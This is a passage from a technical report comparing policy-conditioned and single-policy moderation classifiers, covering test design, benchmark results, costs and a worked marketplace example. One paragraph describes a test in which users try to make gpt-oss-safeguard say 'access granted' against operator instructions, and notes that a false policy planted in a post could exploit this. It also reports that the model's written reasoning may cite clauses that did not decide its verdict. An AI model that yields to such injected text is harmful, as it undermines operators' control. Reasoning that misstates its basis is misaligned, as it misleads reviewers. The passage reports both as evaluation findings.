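The held-out half of Song and colleagues' test also has 1,000 examples and 12 policies, and PolicyShiftGuard-7B classified 70% of the examples correctly. The correlation between its results on examples of the same policy is probably well above 0.1, because it was right on 15% of the 150 examples for one policy and about 80% of the others. If we count each example under the policy it was designed to test, that difference alone implies a correlation of roughly 0.25 and a margin of error of about 13 points.

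Comparing two models on the same policies is more precise, because both face the same difficult ones. We can take the difference in score on each policy and see how much those differences vary. On SafeEditBench, training on edited pairs changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores by +6.8, +2.5, −1.5, +1.7 and −4.2 points on L1 through L5, respectively. The average change is +1.1 points, with a margin of about 5 points either way, so these results are no real evidence of an improvement.

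### A procedure for testing

1. Group the policies into families and hold out whole families. All versions of one policy belong together (unlike in CoPE's tests), and so do all policies on one subject if the aim is to test new subjects.
2. Have different people write the test policies, and use different language models for any synthetic ones. Otherwise the classifier may benefit from knowing one author's habits, as SingGuard may have done. The SafePyramid team never let a model validate its own policies.
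3. Keep the content separate too, including edited copies and near-duplicates. A classifier could otherwise remember a text along with its old label.
4. Include matched pairs, and report the accuracy for each policy alongside a paired score such as the Policy Shift Score.
5. Run the controls on the same examples.
6. Test the untrained base model and calculate the score for flagging everything. Without the first, nobody can tell what the training added.
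7. Add a random sample of real content, in which violations are rare. Shieldstral's false alarms on Bluesky are hard to see in a balanced test.
8. Calculate the margin of error from the variation between policies.

A test can cover many policies with few labels. Testing 60 policies on 20 texts each requires 1,200 labels. At 70% accuracy and a within-policy correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would be about 4 points, half that of a test with 12 policies and 10,000 labels. Using the same texts under several policies widens the margin a little, because results for the same text also tend to be alike.

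### How much evidence there is for each degree

Here are the main published tests, sorted by the greatest degree of novelty that each one reaches:

| Degree | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New wording or layout | Li and colleagues' reordered rules | DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% |
| New combination | Li and colleagues' shuffled and deleted rules | LPG: 72.2% accuracy |
| New boundary | CoPE's held-out variants | CoPE-A: F1 of 91 on hate speech |
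| New boundary | *Shieldstral*'s second taxonomy | Shieldstral: F1 of 91 |
| New boundary | Majumdar and colleagues' random Bluesky posts | Shieldstral: F1 of 13 |
| New subject | DynaGuard on formatting instructions (IFEval) | DynaGuard-8B: F1 of 73 |
| New subject | *SafePyramid*'s fictional frameworks | GPT-5.5: 12.9% of lists exactly right |
| Contradiction | Alloula and colleagues' altered definitions | Judges changed about 5% of verdicts, instead of more than 15% |
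| Contradiction | SingGuard's newly prohibited harmless content | SingGuard: 57.0% accuracy |
| Contradiction | Song and colleagues' held-out policies | PolicyShiftGuard-7B: 69.9% accuracy |
| Contradiction | *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*'s five policies | PolicyShiftGuard-7B: 61.7 on average |

Most of the evidence is on policies that draw new boundaries within known harm areas, and classifiers do well on these in developers' own tests. The Bluesky result suggests that this performance may not carry over to a platform's own policy and traffic. Reworded and recombined policies should be the easiest cases, but few teams test them separately, and DynaGuard-8B struggled even with reordered rules.

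There is little evidence on how well classifiers follow policies about new subjects. Some tests use formatting instructions, which are unlike most moderation rules, and others use fictional frameworks, which are harder than anything a forum is likely to write. None of these tests focuses on rules that fall somewhere in between, such as a spoiler ban or a rule about cash-only sales.

There is good evidence that untrained models and ordinary guardrails often fail on rules that contradict common judgement. The evidence that training on varied policies helps is promising but thin, consisting mainly of PolicyShiftGuard's 13-point gain on SafeEditBench and SingGuard's 19-point gain on newly prohibited harmless content. Researchers or language models wrote all the contradictory rules in these tests, so we don't yet know how the same classifiers would handle the odd rules that real platforms write.

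## Choosing between a policy-conditioned classifier and one trained for a single policy

A marketplace that bans cash-only sales can't assume that a classifier will enforce the ban just because the rule is in its prompt. It has three main designs to choose from:

- A reasoning model reads the policy and writes out its thinking before it answers.
- A small policy-conditioned classifier, such as the 9-billion-parameter CoPE-A, reads the policy and answers immediately.
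- A single-policy classifier reads only the content and needs retraining whenever its policy changes.

### gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner

The best-known reasoning model for this purpose is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025. It comes in two sizes, 120b and 20b, named for their approximate number of parameters in billions. Both are fine-tuned from OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models and use an approach OpenAI first developed for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner.

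OpenAI describes the training of Safety Reasoner only briefly. It first used reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding the model for matching the correct judgements of human experts. OpenAI can now update a policy faster than it could retrain a classifier. It often launches a new model under stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. This flexibility takes a lot of compute, and in some launches safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of the total.

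OpenAI has published even less about how it trained gpt-oss-safeguard. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the models learned "to reason from a provided policy", and their training included no additional biological or cybersecurity data. The company does not say who wrote the training policies, how many there were, whether the same content appeared with opposite labels under different policies, or whether the policies in its tests also appeared in training.

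The training data for gpt-oss-safeguard may well have contained label flips. If OpenAI's experts labelled similar content before and after a policy was loosened, some of their labels would have changed without anyone planning it. But this is a guess, so the model isn't evidence for or against training on contradictory policies.

OpenAI's later releases concern other products. Its Decisions API, which quickly answers questions that have a fixed set of possible answers, became generally available in October 2026. OpenAI (2026) also published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has sections on the data, deduplication and training, so OpenAI has documented this single-purpose classifier in more detail than its policy-conditioned one.

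Operators can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, which helps when they revise a policy. However, OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the supplied policy, so a clause cited in the reasoning may not have determined the verdict.

The fine-tuning may also have made the models easier to manipulate. In one chat test, a user tried to make the model say "access granted" against its operator's instructions. The 120b model resisted 73% of the time, compared with 78% before the fine-tuning, and the 20b model resisted 51%, compared with 64%. OpenAI does not intend the models for chat, but someone could try to exploit the same weakness by putting a false policy in a post.

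### How good is 46.3%?

OpenAI's main test gives the model several policies at once and asks it to label a text under each. The model gets credit only if every label is right. As with SafePyramid's exact lists, independent errors would multiply, so the accuracy per policy would be the kth root of the score for k policies. OpenAI does not publish k, so the last two columns assume values of 5 and 10:

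| Model | All labels right | Accuracy per policy if k = 5 | Accuracy per policy if k = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 88% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 86% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 85% | 92% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 85% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 80% | 89% |

Under either assumption, fine-tuning removed about 30% of the 120b model's errors. It put two fairly small models slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking, then one of OpenAI's strongest reasoning models.

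The estimates per policy are probably too high, because errors tend to cluster on difficult texts. In the extreme case, where a model that mislabels a text under one policy mislabels it under all of them, the accuracy per policy would be only 46.3%. Even 93% may be less impressive than it sounds. If each text violated one policy out of ten, a program that always answered "allowed" would get 90% of the individual labels right, though it would never get all ten right for any text.

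The gains were much smaller on two public tests of familiar harms. The 120b model's F1 rose from 80.4 to 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset and from 76.7 to 79.3 on ToxicChat, a set of messages to a chatbot. ShieldGemma scored 81 to 82 on the moderation dataset without reasoning. The improvement was largest where the model had to apply several of OpenAI's own policies together. The model may have become better at reading policies in general, or it may have learned how OpenAI's experts interpret those policies.

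OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled samples can still outperform its own gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. But most platforms don't have that many labelled examples for each policy.

### BARRED's synthetic boundary cases

In *BARRED*, from April 2026, Mazza and Levi of the company Plurai try to replace those labelled examples with 1,000 synthetic ones. Their method needs only a written rule and a few unlabelled examples (between 10 and 30 in their experiments). GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, does all the work of writing and checking:

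1. It lists the dimensions along which cases can vary, such as where in a conversation a violation occurs. For each dimension, it suggests many specific values with their probabilities.
2. A program picks a dimension, a value and a target label at random, with both labels equally likely.
3. GPT-5-mini writes a difficult case that should get the target label, and explains why it should.
4. One copy of the model, the Advocate, defends the label and never changes its mind. Two other copies, the Judges, assess the case for up to two rounds. One Judge interprets the rule leniently and the other strictly.
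5. If both Judges agree with the target label, the case enters the training set. Otherwise, GPT-5-mini rewrites the case to answer their objections and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

One rule bans chatbots from disclosing the GPS coordinates of individual employees. GPT-5-mini had to write an acceptable conversation in which the coordinates belonged to general locations, but in its first version the chatbot gave the coordinates of three named technicians. Both Judges labelled this a violation, so GPT-5-mini rewrote the conversation to have the chatbot refuse to locate the technicians and give the coordinates of two service centres.

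BARRED keeps the policy fixed and changes the content, the reverse of policy perturbation. BARRED produces hard examples on both sides of a single boundary. A classifier trained on them learns where that boundary is, but not how to respond if a change to the policy moves it.

The checking seems essential. In an ablation, a model trained on checked cases was right on 85% of human-curated test examples. Accuracy fell to 58% without checking, and to 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own cases. A second opinion from the same model helped here, perhaps because the Judges had different instructions. But the Judges can still misread the rule in the same way as the writer, and the method discards cases they never agree on, which may include those a platform most needs to settle.

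Mazza and Levi tested four tasks. Two use rules from DynaBench, the GPS rule and a rule on how a chatbot should respond when a user keeps repeating a message. The third asks whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions, and the fourth whether a text contains health advice. These are the accuracies on the human-curated tests, in per cent:

| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health | Average |
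| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained | 48 | 53 | 50 | 60 | 52.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B with BARRED | 92 | 80 | 87 | 79 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B with BARRED | 93 | 85 | 92 | 85 | 88.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano with BARRED | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 | 91.3 |

Training on 1,000 synthetic examples raised Qwen2.5-14B from about chance to 89%, a very large gain for so little data. The evidence that the 3B model is better than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is much weaker. It was ahead on three tasks and level on the fourth, but its total lead was only about 16 correct answers out of 634. Mazza and Levi write that their 3B models match or outperform frontier models, but GPT-5-mini beat the 3B model on three of the four tasks.

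The 3B model also led on four synthetic tests, by 14 points on health advice and by 2 or 3 on the others. People checked those labels, but the texts came from a procedure much like the one that produced the training data, so the human-curated results are a better guide. All four tasks have short criteria. The experiments don't cover a long policy whose clauses modify one another, where training a classifier on one policy might help most.

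### One policy, three designs

*Iris Content Guard* provides a comparison of all three designs under a single policy with 14 categories of harm. Reflection, an AI company, trained Iris Content Guard on that policy, using 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 that a larger model had scored. The other models in this table received the policy in their prompts:

| Model | Tokens written | Compute per item | F1, requests | F1, responses | Harmful requests caught | Harmful responses caught |
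| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris Content Guard | 0 | 1.0 | 88.8 | 89.0 | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| Shieldstral | 1 | 2.0 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 40.4% | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1,758 | 3.0 | 76.5 | 67.9 | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 875 | 3.2 | 74.7 | 64.7 | 62.3% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 627 | 5.3 | 88.5 | 80.3 | 46.6% | 31.0% |

For the last two columns, Reflection set each model's threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of safe items. A platform with few human reviewers needs this kind of limit, but reasoning models perform poorly under it. After writing out their reasoning, they assign almost all the probability to one answer, so most scores are close to 0 or 1. A threshold strict enough to remove false alarms also removes many correct detections.

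These results support OpenAI's statement about dedicated classifiers, with two reservations. First, Reflection wrote the policy and built the test, and language models labelled the responses. Second, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, nearly matched Iris Content Guard's F1 on requests just by reading the policy. On public request datasets, after Reflection removed items whose labels conflicted with its policy, both models scored 94% and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 86%. A strong enough general-purpose model can evidently follow a conventional policy as well as a dedicated classifier, but it uses several times the compute.

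### Speed, price and retraining

Fixed classifiers have long been used to moderate live chat, because models that write out an answer can take seconds. Developers of small policy-conditioned classifiers are trying to close this gap in speed. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that reads a platform's policy and scores several categories at once, quickly enough for live chat.

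Checking many policies in one pass can reduce accuracy, because the answer to one question influences the answers to others. Zentropi trained CoPE-B-S1 to keep its answers independent, but still suggests asking uncertain questions again separately before taking serious action. The company also trained the model on more subjects than it used for the predecessor, and the steerability score rose from 0.634 to 0.766. This fits the idea that variety helps, but Zentropi also changed other parts of the model.

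A long policy costs less if the software processes it once and reuses the result for every message. For its Decisions API, OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens of new input, $0.01 per million tokens of reused input, and nothing for output, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 宣布全面开放决策 API* on the Chinese news site DoNews.

How an operator runs a model can affect cost more than which design the operator chooses. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who sell no moderation systems, tested 33 of them in *BELLS-O*. Qwen3Guard-8B, a classifier with its own built-in policy, cost $0.129 per 1,000 prompts when run one prompt at a time and $0.004 when run in batches. The general-purpose gpt-oss-120b cost $0.064 through a hosted service. The two models detected obviously harmful prompts at similar rates (94.9% and 93.5%), but Qwen3Guard answered in 0.19 seconds and gpt-oss-120b in 0.72.

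Some fixed rules can be enforced without a language model. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives a cost of $0.17 per million requests for a simple classifier that weighs the words in a text, and $4.03 for the cheapest ready-made guard model on a graphics processor. The simple classifier was about as accurate as fine-tuned language models at detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards, but only on texts like those in its training data.

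### A worked choice

Suppose a second-hand marketplace wants to check its live chat. All the following figures are invented except the two prices from Zentropi and the 875 tokens of reasoning from the Iris comparison:

- Users send 30 million messages a month, averaging 100 tokens, and 1% of them violate a policy.
- There are 12 policies of 500 tokens each, and the marketplace changes six of them a month.
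- Messages should appear within half a second.
- The reasoning model costs $0.03 per million tokens read (Zentropi's figure for gpt-oss-120b) and $0.20 per million written. It writes 250 tokens a second.
- Both kinds of small classifier cost $0.01 per million tokens, like CoPE-B-S1.
- Rewriting and testing a policy costs $100. A single-policy classifier needs another $300 for new synthetic data and training.

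The monthly costs are then:

| | Reasoning model | Small policy-conditioned classifier | Twelve single-policy classifiers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens read per message | 6,100 | 6,100 | 1,200 |
| Running cost | $10,740 | $1,830 | $360 |
| Six policy changes | $600 | $600 | $2,400 |
| Total | $11,340 | $2,430 | $2,760 |

The reasoning model takes about 3.5 seconds to write its answer, so it is too slow to check every message as well as too expensive. The other two designs cost about the same. The single-policy classifiers save $1,470 in running costs and add $300 per policy change, so they are cheaper if the marketplace makes fewer than

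1,470 / 300 = 4.9

changes a month. With ten times as many messages, they would be cheaper up to 49 changes a month. A very large platform with stable rules should therefore lean towards single-policy classifiers, and a small one that often revises its rules should lean towards a policy-conditioned classifier.

The marketplace changes its policy six times a month, so it should start with the small policy-conditioned classifier, mainly because a new policy can take effect the same day. But if the classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable messages, it will flag 270,000 violations and 1,485,000 acceptable messages a month, and only 15% of its flags will be correct.

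The marketplace can send those 1.76 million messages to the reasoning model for about $630. If that model confirms 90% of the violations and clears 90% of the rest, 62% of the remaining flags will be correct, and the system will catch 81% of all violations. This second check would miss the half-second target, so the marketplace has to hold the flagged messages for a few seconds or show them and remove any violations later. OpenAI similarly uses small classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner, which sometimes finishes its review after the user has seen the output.

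Violations that the small classifier misses never reach the reasoning model. This matters most for rules like the ban on cash-only sales, because small classifiers have been much less reliable on held-out policies that contradict common judgement. Before launch, the marketplace should label about 100 messages for each policy and test the classifier on them with and without the relevant clause.

If the classifier ignores the ban on cash-only sales, the marketplace can train a single-policy classifier for that rule alone. The first version would cost about $300 to train and $30 a month to run. The other 11 policies would stay in the prompt, where staff can edit them without retraining.
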